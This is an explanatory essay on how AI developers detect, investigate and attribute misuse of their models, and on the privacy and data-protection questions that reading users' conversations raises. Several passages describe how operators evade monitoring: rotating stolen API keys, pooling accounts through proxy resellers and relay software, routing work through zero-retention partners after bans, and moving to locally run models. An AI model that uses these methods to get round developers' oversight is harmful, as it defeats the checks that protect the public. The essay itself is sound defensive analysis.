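# AI Companies as Threat Intelligence and Attribution Bodies

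## What AI companies do when they investigate misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that builds the Claude AI models, linked an influence operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates. An influence operation is an effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, and this one mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood. The first evidence came from a customer's account, where the user's standing instructions to Claude named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic removed the account and described the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. Ten years earlier, a finding like this would most likely have come from an intelligence service, a newspaper or a security firm.

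Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier developers, companies that build and run the most capable AI models. Each now has staff who watch for misuse of its services, investigate it and publish part of what they find. They produce threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or abusing systems, how and why, that others can use to defend themselves. *The ethics and perils of APT research* (Guerrero-Saade, 2015) defines intelligence as what results when analysts combine private and public information to help somebody make a decision. By this definition, a log of a million suspicious conversations is only raw data, but the discovery that a group is using invented applicants and referees to get jobs at Western companies is intelligence, because an employer can act on it.

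Attribution is the judgement about who is responsible. Investigators usually start without knowing the name of the threat actor, the person or group behind the activity. They group the accounts and events that seem to belong to that actor into an activity cluster, which Anthropic labels GTG (for Generative Threat Group) plus a number. They may then attribute the cluster to a person, a company or a government, and the attribution can stop at any of these levels. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not establish which customers had commissioned the articles and found no evidence that a government had directed them.

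Analysts attach a confidence level (low, medium or high) to a judgement to show how well the evidence supports it. This is not the same as a probability, since an analyst can have high confidence, on good evidence, that an event is unlikely. "State-sponsored" means that a government directs or pays for the activity, while "state-aligned" means only that the activity serves the government's aims. Writers do not always distinguish between the two. In a single case study on propaganda in the Central African Republic, Anthropic wrote of a "Russian state-aligned" operation and then of a "Russian state-directed" one.

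An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a domain, an IP address or a file fingerprint, that lets others check whether the same actor has reached them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a few banned accounts with possible ties to North Korea. Their users had been debugging code that contained web addresses, previously unknown to defenders, where the actors stored program files. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now reliably detect the files. Defenders can use such indicators even if they doubt the attribution.

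### From security firms to AI developers

Security firms took up this work in earnest in the 2010s. They sold and published reports on "advanced persistent threats", the industry's loose label for espionage that uses malicious software, and these reports exposed government operations. In September 2015, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the Russian-founded firm Kaspersky Lab, told the Virus Bulletin conference that people in his field had become "intelligence brokers" without admitting it.

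He made the case by comparing a firm's work with an intelligence agency's cycle, which he divided into five steps: request, gather, analyse, strategise and deliver. An agency starts from a customer's question, which limits the inquiry, while a firm starts from a suspected breach or a malware sample with no context and has no such limits. The firm gathers evidence by taking the malware apart, exploring the servers that control it and studying the victims. Its analysts, mostly computer scientists, were in his view politically naive. They presented hypotheses as facts and avoided conclusions that might upset likely customers. At the fourth step, an agency decides what its customer should receive, but firms had left that decision to their sales and publicity departments and then published the results, which no agency would do.

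Guerrero-Saade thought that firms with a competent strategist would stop publishing and serve a closed circle of partners. AI developers have instead made public reports their standard product. Parts of his criticism still apply to them. A developer also starts from a fragment of evidence, without a customer's question to frame the investigation, and reports of catching wrongdoers are good publicity. But unlike the firms he described, a developer can close the account it investigates, so the investigation has a practical use even if nobody reads the report.

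The AI companies' own series of disclosures began on 14 February 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI published blog posts that morning, along with principles for dealing with state-backed hackers that included blocking their accounts, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024). The disclosure covered five groups, two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to SecureWorld (2024), they had used AI for reconnaissance, deceiving people, writing scripts and avoiding detection. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave such groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work.

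That judgement has aged. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign that carried out attacks autonomously, and by September 2026 it was finding the same way of working among criminals and lone activists. In most of the cyber operations in its 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. (Anthropic picked its cases for being notable and new, so "most" describes the selection and not the general run of misuse.)

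OpenAI publishes most often. It followed the first post with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that May, and in 2025 it issued collections of cases in February, June and October. The June collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), had ten cases involving social engineering, covert influence and cyber threats. In 2026 OpenAI turned to narrower reports. It published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. That month it also announced action against a fraud operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, which TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A report on Russian and Iranian front organisations, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, followed in October.

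Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. It released reports in March, August and November 2025, and its next, in September 2026, covered seven kinds of harm: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which developers call illicit when a rival does it covertly and against their terms. It differs from the other six because the accused is often another AI company.

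Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes the company's reports. It released its first study in January 2025 and has since published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* about once a quarter, in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. The group writes mainly about hacking and information operations, and began covering distillation in February 2026. It covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Google's own Gemini models.

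### What a developer can see

OpenAI places AI companies between the providers of email, hosting and internet access that an operation uses and the websites and social networks where its results appear. An operator may use one AI model for many tasks, from fixing code to drafting posts. The model's developer can then see these tasks side by side, even when they look unrelated from outside.

A cluster OpenAI named "Sponsored Discontent" shows how this helps. Its users, probably in China, generated short English comments against the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, which accounts on X then posted. OpenAI wrote that, on that evidence alone, it might have attributed the activity to "Spamouflage", a known Chinese influence campaign. But the same users also produced long Spanish articles criticising the United States, and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran them, one of them under the label "sponsored".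 Someone watching only X, or only the Peruvian press, would have had little reason to connect the comments with the articles.

People running an operation can also use a model for its paperwork. Radio Lengo Songo seemed to be a local station to listeners in the Central African Republic. Anthropic saw a Russian-speaking user in the capital ask Claude for employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also had Claude write criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and asked it which employees to keep and which to fire. It is hard to think of another outside company that would have seen these documents.

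Anthropic also claims an advantage in timing. A social media site usually finds an operation after its posts are already circulating, whereas an AI developer may find it while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, which was still at the pilot stage. Anthropic also says it stopped the LKM network early, although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little visible response, so "early" in this case meant before the network had gained much of an audience.

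AI companies cannot directly see what happens to text or code after it leaves their service. Anthropic acknowledges this for influence operations, and after that point relies on public sources and data from other platforms. In the Emirati case, it had seen testimony that the user ghost-wrote for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, but it could not confirm whether the testimony had reached its audience.

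A developer also cannot see work done on other companies' models. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, which it named "Peer Review", whose users were debugging code for a tool to monitor protests abroad and claimed to be feeding the tool's reports to Chinese security services. The code called on a Llama model, which Meta offers for download, so the tool could run on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used it, or where. When users host a model themselves, there may be no company with a record of the conversations. In other cases, competing companies each hold part of the record. A user in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news with Claude also had it write about 1,500 image prompts. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic supposes that the prompts went to another company's model. By February 2026, OpenAI was warning in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*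 (2026) that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work.

Some of the work in influence operations involves no AI model. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a sham research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who seem not to have known whom they were working for.

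### How other investigators see the same operation

A security firm investigates an operation from the victim's side. Its researchers start with a client's suspected breach or a malware sample in a shared repository and work backwards. They can establish what the intruder took and which servers received it, but they seldom learn who wanted it. Guerrero-Saade stressed that malware searching for particular documents shows what its operators are after, but not who will finally read the stolen files. An AI developer may find that information written down, as Anthropic did in the Emirati instructions, although a name in a file does not prove that the person asked for the work.

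Google has both kinds of evidence, because its threat group draws on Gemini's records and on the cases of Mandiant, its incident-response business. The group's May 2026 report describes a criminal script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The group had high confidence that an AI model had helped write the script, which contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, but it did not believe the model was Gemini. Finding the user would have required the account records of whichever company ran the model.

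Unlike AI developers, social media platforms have the posts themselves, the accounts that spread them and data on how many people respond. After OpenAI banned accounts that were writing messages for a romance scam, it shared its findings with other companies, and Meta's investigators concluded that the activity appeared to come from a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia".

State agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and compel companies to hand over records. They also have three protections that Guerrero-Saade found missing in private firms: a recognised reason to do the work, legal cover for their staff, and insulation from the political consequences. AI developers mostly lack these protections too. Guerrero-Saade also asked whether a researcher who enters an attacker's server is committing a crime. That is not much of a concern for developers searching their own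 records, but they do have to answer to their customers about privacy.

### The steps of an investigation

An investigation usually starts with a tip or with an alert from a classifier, an automated model that scores conversations or accounts for signs of a given kind of misuse. Anthropic got a tip about the Central African case from researchers at the project All Eyes on Wagner, and about one in Kenya from OpenAI. Investigators then examine the account and look for others with the same habits or infrastructure, because they want to find what OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, calls "patterns of threat actor behavior" rather than single exchanges. They compare their evidence with public sources and other companies' findings, and judge who is responsible and how sure they are. The company bans the accounts, which it can do without identifying who is behind them,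 and adds the pattern to its detection systems. It decides how much evidence to publish, which indicators to attach and what to say about the scale of the harm. It may also pass information to other companies, the authorities and victims, before or after it publishes the report. After publication, the accused can respond, and outside researchers can test the evidence the company has given them.

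## Detecting misuse and reading users' conversations

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and harder for the immune system to fight. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because the apparently civilian applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Its staff linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

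Software can instantly decide whether to block a single exchange. Finding out who sent a request and what else they are doing usually requires a person to read conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

### From an alert to an investigation

The company sets a threshold for the classifier's score, above which the software may block the reply, save the conversation or queue it for a person to read. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. The score reflects how closely the text resembles known misuse, which may have little to do with what the user intends. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins in projects they described as mainly therapeutic, and the biology classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these were new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.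 Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the good uses in such a field while preventing the bad ones, and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

Some misuse does not show up in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because it did not show the false advertising or the charges for messages. Hacking can also be hard to spot from single requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, several requests may each look like ordinary research but together point to an attempted attack.

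A company can examine many conversations without having people read them by letting a model summarise them. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a system. Claude first noted the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then grouped similar conversations, and Claude wrote a title and description for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. The system discarded groups that were too small and arranged the rest in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. None of their conversations broke the rules by itself, but the prompts had a similar structure. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. The analysts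 saw descriptions instead of conversations, but Claude had processed every conversation in the sample, and anyone who wanted to act on a suspicious group had to go back to the accounts.

When someone outside the company reports a website, a fake profile or a piece of malware, the company works back from it, searching its records for the account used to help make it. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects personal data from "trusted security and safety partners" to prevent fraud and abuse.

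A human reviewer then decides whether the alert or tip was right and whether to search for linked accounts, which may share a payment card, a network address, a style of invented email address or a set of prompts. OpenAI connected a small set of accounts in February 2026 whose users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland Chinese office hours and reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Many harmless people do all of this, but these accounts stood out because their users also drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy.

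A real link between accounts can mislead investigators. Anthropic found an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and traced its logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. The account was a relay run by a proxy reseller, an intermediary that sells access and hides the real users, and it carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. An investigator who opens such an account to study one person will also find the other customers' messages. Anthropic can also require a suspicious user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

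Zero data retention hindered the chikungunya investigation. Under this arrangement, the developer does not store a business customer's prompts and replies. The platform sent its researchers' requests through a service with zero retention, but its programmers used Claude on resold and fake accounts outside that arrangement, where they described the researchers as customers. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had found. The operator returned within days, and its researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

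### Who may read what, and for how long

All three companies use software to check consumers' conversations and allow some people to read some of them. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a ChatGPT conversation for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support, to deal with legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of the last. OpenAI logs every access.

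A user who opts out of training has therefore not opted out of abuse investigations. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) makes the same distinction. Turning off a setting called Keep Activity stops human reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still help check those chats for safety. Google removes the connection to the user's account before it sends chats to outside contractors. This protects the user's privacy, but an investigator tracing linked accounts needs to know which account each chat came from.

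Businesses that build a model into their own software through an API can get stronger privacy protection. OpenAI normally keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic, which may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. It lets approved customers keep their content out of the logs, and makes them responsible for their own users' conduct. OpenAI still keeps images from these customers that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can check them. It can also withdraw the exemption from a particular customer, for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. OpenAI must first give the customer written notice, which is fair to innocent businesses but also warns any that are misusing the models.

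Anthropic's zero retention has a similar exception. Under its *API and data retention* terms, the company does not store prompts or replies after answering, but it may keep the text of a conversation for up to two years if its software flags it.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required business customers of its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Fable, to let it store their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic has exempted some organisations. Nothing changed for consumers,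 because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

Google (2026) promises the business, school and government customers of its Workspace office software that their content "is not human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside their organisation without permission. This could mean that nobody at Google reads the content, or only that nobody reads it to train models. Customers with confidential content would need to ask Google which it means.

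The companies differ more in how long they store data than in their rules on access. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the longest fixed period, which applies to the classifier's score.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed material |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for individuals (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | No stated limit for banned content and accounts |
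| OpenAI's API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Claude for individuals (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Claude's API with zero retention (Anthropic) | No storage after the reply | Up to 2 years |
| Mythos-class models for businesses (Anthropic) | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation |
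| Gemini app for individuals (Google) | 18 months by default, 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years after human review |

For Claude's individual users, an automated flag is enough to start the longer period. Nobody has to confirm that the user did anything wrong.

OpenAI has tried to avoid a storage requirement like Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described the two policies as competing ways to meet the same need for context over time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out the company's approach, called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or are stored encrypted on OpenAI's, with the customer holding the keys. Software compares related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's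 employees cannot read the text even when the software flags it.

The software still has to read the customer's content, but the customer is protected from curious or careless employees, and from anyone who might compel or bribe them. How well this protects the customer depends on whether the software sends as little as OpenAI promises. The offer covers only eligible business customers, not individual ChatGPT users.

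### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if the behaviour it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service has one billion users, of whom 10,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second, more careful review then keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

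| Stage | Malicious users | Innocent users | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | about 1 billion | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 9,000 | about 1 million | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 8,100 | about 10,000 | 45% |

A user flagged by the classifier is almost a thousand times more likely to be guilty of misuse than the average user, but more than 99% of flagged users have done nothing wrong. If reviewers spend five minutes on each, they need about 84,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 42 people. A company with a billion users can afford that, but its users lose privacy, because strangers read the conversations of a million innocent people to find 9,000 guilty ones.

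If a company banned everyone left on the list after the second review, most of the people it banned would be innocent, and it would still have missed 1,900 of the malicious users. A third review as good as the second would raise the malicious share of the list to about 99%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the earlier ones, which is seldom the case. If the classifier flags a virologist's legitimate work, two reviewers in succession may well find it alarming too.

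The example also assumes one score per user. If the classifier judged each conversation separately, with the same 0.1% false alarm rate, someone who had 100 conversations would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Among a billion such users, about 95 million would be falsely flagged at least once.

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, used this kind of arithmetic in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006) to argue against searching Americans' communications for terrorist plots. His hypothetical system raised a billion false alarms for every plot it found. He accepted that similar searches work for credit card fraud, because fraud is common, follows known patterns and is easy to check. Misuse of AI includes both kinds of problem. Romance scams are frequent and repetitive, so a classifier has many examples to learn from, whereas a state's hackers may be a handful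 of users in a billion and try to look like everyone else.

A company can improve these odds more by choosing where to look than by refining the classifier. Suppose, again for illustration, that investigators have found 10,000 accounts linked to a network they have already banned, and that a tenth of those accounts are malicious. The same classifier would correctly flag 900 accounts and wrongly flag only nine. Tips and linked accounts are valuable because they narrow the search in this way. In practice, the classifier would flag more innocent accounts, since innocent customers of a proxy reseller share many of the habits that make the malicious ones look suspicious.

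How much proof a company needs should depend on what it is about to do. If it blocks one reply on a weak suspicion, an innocent user loses a few minutes. If it bans them, they may lose their work, and a public accusation could harm them more.

Appeals are supposed to correct mistakes, but malicious users can appeal too, and a detailed explanation of a ban teaches them what to avoid next time. Under Private Safety Processing, the employee who considers an appeal also cannot open the conversation that caused the ban. OpenAI proposes that customers investigate in their own records and choose whether to share the relevant text, so an innocent business may have to give up some of its privacy to prove its innocence. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, listed appeals among the challenges of such systems.

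### People who never agreed to the terms

Users' conversations also contain information about other people, who may not have accounts themselves. The 25,000 people who wrote to the fake dating profiles had no agreement with Anthropic and believed they were writing to a person. Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found some in which people disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI found status reports that listed each victim and the sum the scammers hoped to extract. It blacked out the victims' details before publishing an excerpt.

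The hardest case is in the part of Anthropic's September 2026 report that accused Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic said DeepSeek did the same with selected users, and that Xiaomi ran its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

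Anthropic then described some of these customers' activity. One Kimi user, whom it judged likely to have ties to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. A DeepSeek user was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the requests contained working credentials for a government database. Engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau had also used DeepSeek. The conversations from Xiaomi contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

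None of these users had chosen Claude, and the person on the cameras had not chosen any AI service. The user was now watching that person, and so, indirectly, was an American company. Anthropic therefore needs a justification other than consent for what it did with this material.

Anthropic had a fair justification for reading the requests. They arrived through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it could hardly have established that they came from another company's customers without looking at some of them. Publishing what it found is more debatable. Moonshot's customers could not have known where their data had gone, and the report gave them a reason to ask. But a warning that Moonshot had leaked its customers' secrets did not need to include the city, the type of institution and the purpose of the surveillance. A colleague of the user in Chengdu might recognise the case from that description.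 Anthropic would probably reply that the details make the accusation serious, and that a vague one would have been easy to deny. But the details also made the story more damaging to Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to be cautious about its judgement of how much the public needed to know.

The Russian credentials raise a different problem. A security researcher who finds a working password normally warns its owner, but this owner was tied to a hostile state's defence ministry. A developer that passed the password to its own government would be collecting intelligence.

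### The arguments over reading

Defenders of reading users' conversations can point to harms that almost no one else can see. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes a consultant to Mali's national security authorities who used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers on people from the data of the country's mobile operators. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. The people under investigation could not complain to Anthropic because they did not know they were being investigated. In cases like these, reading one official's conversations intrudes on that official's privacy but may protect the privacy of many others.

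It is uncertain how much monitoring conversations protects the people whom misuse could harm. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that some actors had moved to freely available models once Anthropic's safeguards or bans became a nuisance. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. Anthropic learned about the surveillance and could warn the public, but did not stop it.

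The main objection is that a company cannot find the consultant without scanning everyone else. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and other prominent computer security researchers, is the classic version of this argument. It opposes proposals to scan private material on people's phones for illegal content before the material is encrypted. It argues that this would mean searching everybody without suspicion, and that whoever controls the scanner could later change what it looks for.

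The first of these points applies only in part. Two people can exchange messages without a third party reading them, but an AI developer's computers must process a prompt to answer it. Scanning therefore gives the company no new text, although answering a prompt does not require storing it or showing it to staff. The worry about changing targets applies in full. Anthropic's biology investigators searched 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. They had selected the scientists by affiliation, not because of a dangerous request. This may be a sensible way to improve the odds of finding misuse, but a state security service would select people the same way, and outsiders have no say in which institutions count as adversarial.

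Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for much stronger protection. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), he compared conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer, which the law shields from disclosure. But he made exceptions for automated monitoring for serious misuse and for human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to life. By contrast, nobody routinely scans lawyers' meetings with clients for signs of crime. Altman's comparison supports limiting who reads a conversation after it is flagged, but under his exceptions the company would still scan conversations.

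Business customers object on more practical grounds, because many have promised their own clients or patients confidentiality. OpenAI argues that storage requirements like those of some recent frontier models conflict with such promises, though it has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Still, a hospital that has signed a confidentiality agreement must honor it even if a developer has good reasons for storing the data.

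### What data protection law allows

The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version. Under both, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" when it checks Gemini conversations for fraud, abuse and security risks. This basis does not require consent, but the company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble gives preventing fraud and protecting networks as examples, so pursuing scammers and hackers fits quite well, while publishing a report on a government's propaganda fits less easily. The assessment also considers what people could reasonably expect, and a Kimi user could hardly have expected a company in San Francisco to examine their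 files.

Legitimate interests alone do not allow a company to process data about health, religion, sexuality or political opinions. Article 9 prohibits this unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. Investigators of influence operations regularly handle data about political opinions. Under Article 10, private companies may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it. A company's written conclusion that a named person runs a scam could come under that rule.

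Anthropic describes itself as the "data processor" for business customers who use its API, which under the GDPR means a company that handles data on somebody else's instructions. A processor that decides for itself why to process data becomes a "controller" for that work, with a controller's duties to the people whose data it handles. Investigating a customer to protect the service and publish the findings looks very much like the developer's own purpose, unless the contract makes it part of the customer's instructions. For the relayed conversations, Anthropic's customers were accounts under false identities, so it is hard to see whose instructions it could have been following.

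The regulation also gives people rights that complicate secret investigations. A company that obtains someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of using the data. These exceptions cover nearly every scam victim who appears in a scammer's prompts. People can also contest a decision made by software alone, and ask for a human to reconsider it, if it affects them significantly. Losing access to an AI tool probably isn't significant enough for someone who used it for recipes, but a programmer whose job depends on it has a reasonable claim to this protection.

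The GDPR may not help most of the people in the relayed conversations, because they were apparently in China or Russia and had no dealings with a European company. Xiaomi's users may be an exception, because many of their conversations came through services popular in Europe. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company that relies on consent to tell people, and get their separate consent, before it sends their data abroad. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator is investigating the two companies that Anthropic accused of passing customers' data to Claude.

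## Linking accounts to a person, an organisation or a state

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argued that investigators reduce their uncertainty gradually, on three levels. Security researchers had often treated attribution as a technical puzzle that they could either solve or not, depending on the traces an attacker had left. On the tactical level, investigators work out how an intrusion happened, mostly from technical evidence. On the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it belonged to and what kind of attacker could have run it. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible, why, and what follows politically. An answer on one level should lead them to revisit the others with new questions.

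Rid and Buchanan were writing about governments when they said that "attribution is what states make of it". How hard a government looks and how much proof it wants depend on what is at stake. An AI developer has fewer means than a government, but it starts with the suspect's own account and conversations. Its investigators then work up from the account to the cluster of accounts, the individual, the organisation and the state, and they need separate evidence at each level. Two accounts that share a payment card probably have the same user, but the card does not show whether a ministry is funding them.

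### Accounts and clusters

The registered owner of an account may be a victim. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer, and thieves search public code and apps for keys that customers have left there by mistake. A stolen key gives thieves free computing power and hides their identity, because the AI developer's records show the customer's name. An investigator who trusted those records would accuse the victim. Anthropic found a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A sudden change in an account's language,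 working hours or subject is a reason to suspect theft.

Investigators group accounts into a cluster by looking for things that unrelated users seldom share. The LKM network's 70 or so news sites looked independent, but their operator had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites from a single deployment. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which independent newsrooms would be unlikely to do by chance. Anthropic found a weaker link between two of three operations that it connects to Chinese police and state security bodies. Both used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. Any customer of that VPN company may have the same address, so this link alone would group many unrelated users together.

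Proxy resellers also make different users look like a single actor. Anthropic traced two large pools of fraudulent accounts to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, then found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how UNC5673, a China-linked cluster, uses publicly available relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A developer that receives a request from such a pool cannot easily tell which of the pool's users sent it.

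Investigators can also miss a real connection. In an influence operation aimed at Iranians, Anthropic saw no shared account infrastructure and no visible coordination between the users. They did have in common an AI agent platform with stored instructions, the same procedures in every workspace, and references to a contract and to the leadership of the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Similar instructions are useful evidence of a connection, but people copy them. One actor in Anthropic's report was preparing a course on a workflow, and its students could look like one cluster to anyone comparing their prompts.

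### People and employers

The language of a prompt is often better evidence of who is behind an account than the language of the finished text. A Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic had Claude write messages in Syrian dialect to possible informants and translate their replies. Anthropic saw the Chinese instructions behind the fluent Arabic that the recipients read.

When OpenAI investigated accounts that wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, it found that the users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, whereas people in Hong Kong typically write Traditional ones. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably on the mainland, and their working hours supported this. Both clues would also fit an office in Singapore, which uses Simplified characters and is in the same time zone as Beijing. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Singapore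 but not in mainland China, so the users' VPNs make Singapore somewhat less likely. Even together, these clues indicate where the users were but do not identify an employer.

Some users say who they are. Workers in a Cambodian scam operation asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers when they registered with Anthropic, then repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation. Such remarks are fairly good evidence, because a user who wants useful help has a reason to be accurate. But users who are selling something, or expect the model to refuse, have reasons to exaggerate or lie.

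Role-play can lead investigators to misidentify a user, a mistake that investigators of malware never had to worry about. In two of the Chinese surveillance cases, users told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese state. A state employee might write that, but so might a novelist or a contractor preparing a demonstration. The instruction describes the role the model should play, so investigators should not read it as a statement about the user.

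Investigators can identify an organisation more confidently when several unrelated details agree. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units. The units shared no code or staff, but both were building tools for the same central surveillance system, Arman, and Anthropic found evidence that they answered requests from senior officials. It had high confidence that they were associated with Iran's paramilitary security agencies. A report template alone would be weaker evidence, because contractors adopt their clients' formats and bidders copy them. Even honest employees can mislead an investigator. According to Antoniuk, Russian operatives appeared to control the sham research centre in Latin America through an invented identity, so its employees might have done this.

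### State direction

Many people serve a government's or party's aims without taking its orders. The Bangladeshi user who mass-produced false news supported the Awami League, which was out of power, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work. To show direction, investigators need evidence of assignments, money or control, or of access only a government can give. One of the Chinese users, whom Anthropic associates with a municipal cyber police unit, was querying a government surveillance database. Such access is much stronger evidence than official slogans in a prompt, which anyone who reads the state press could write.

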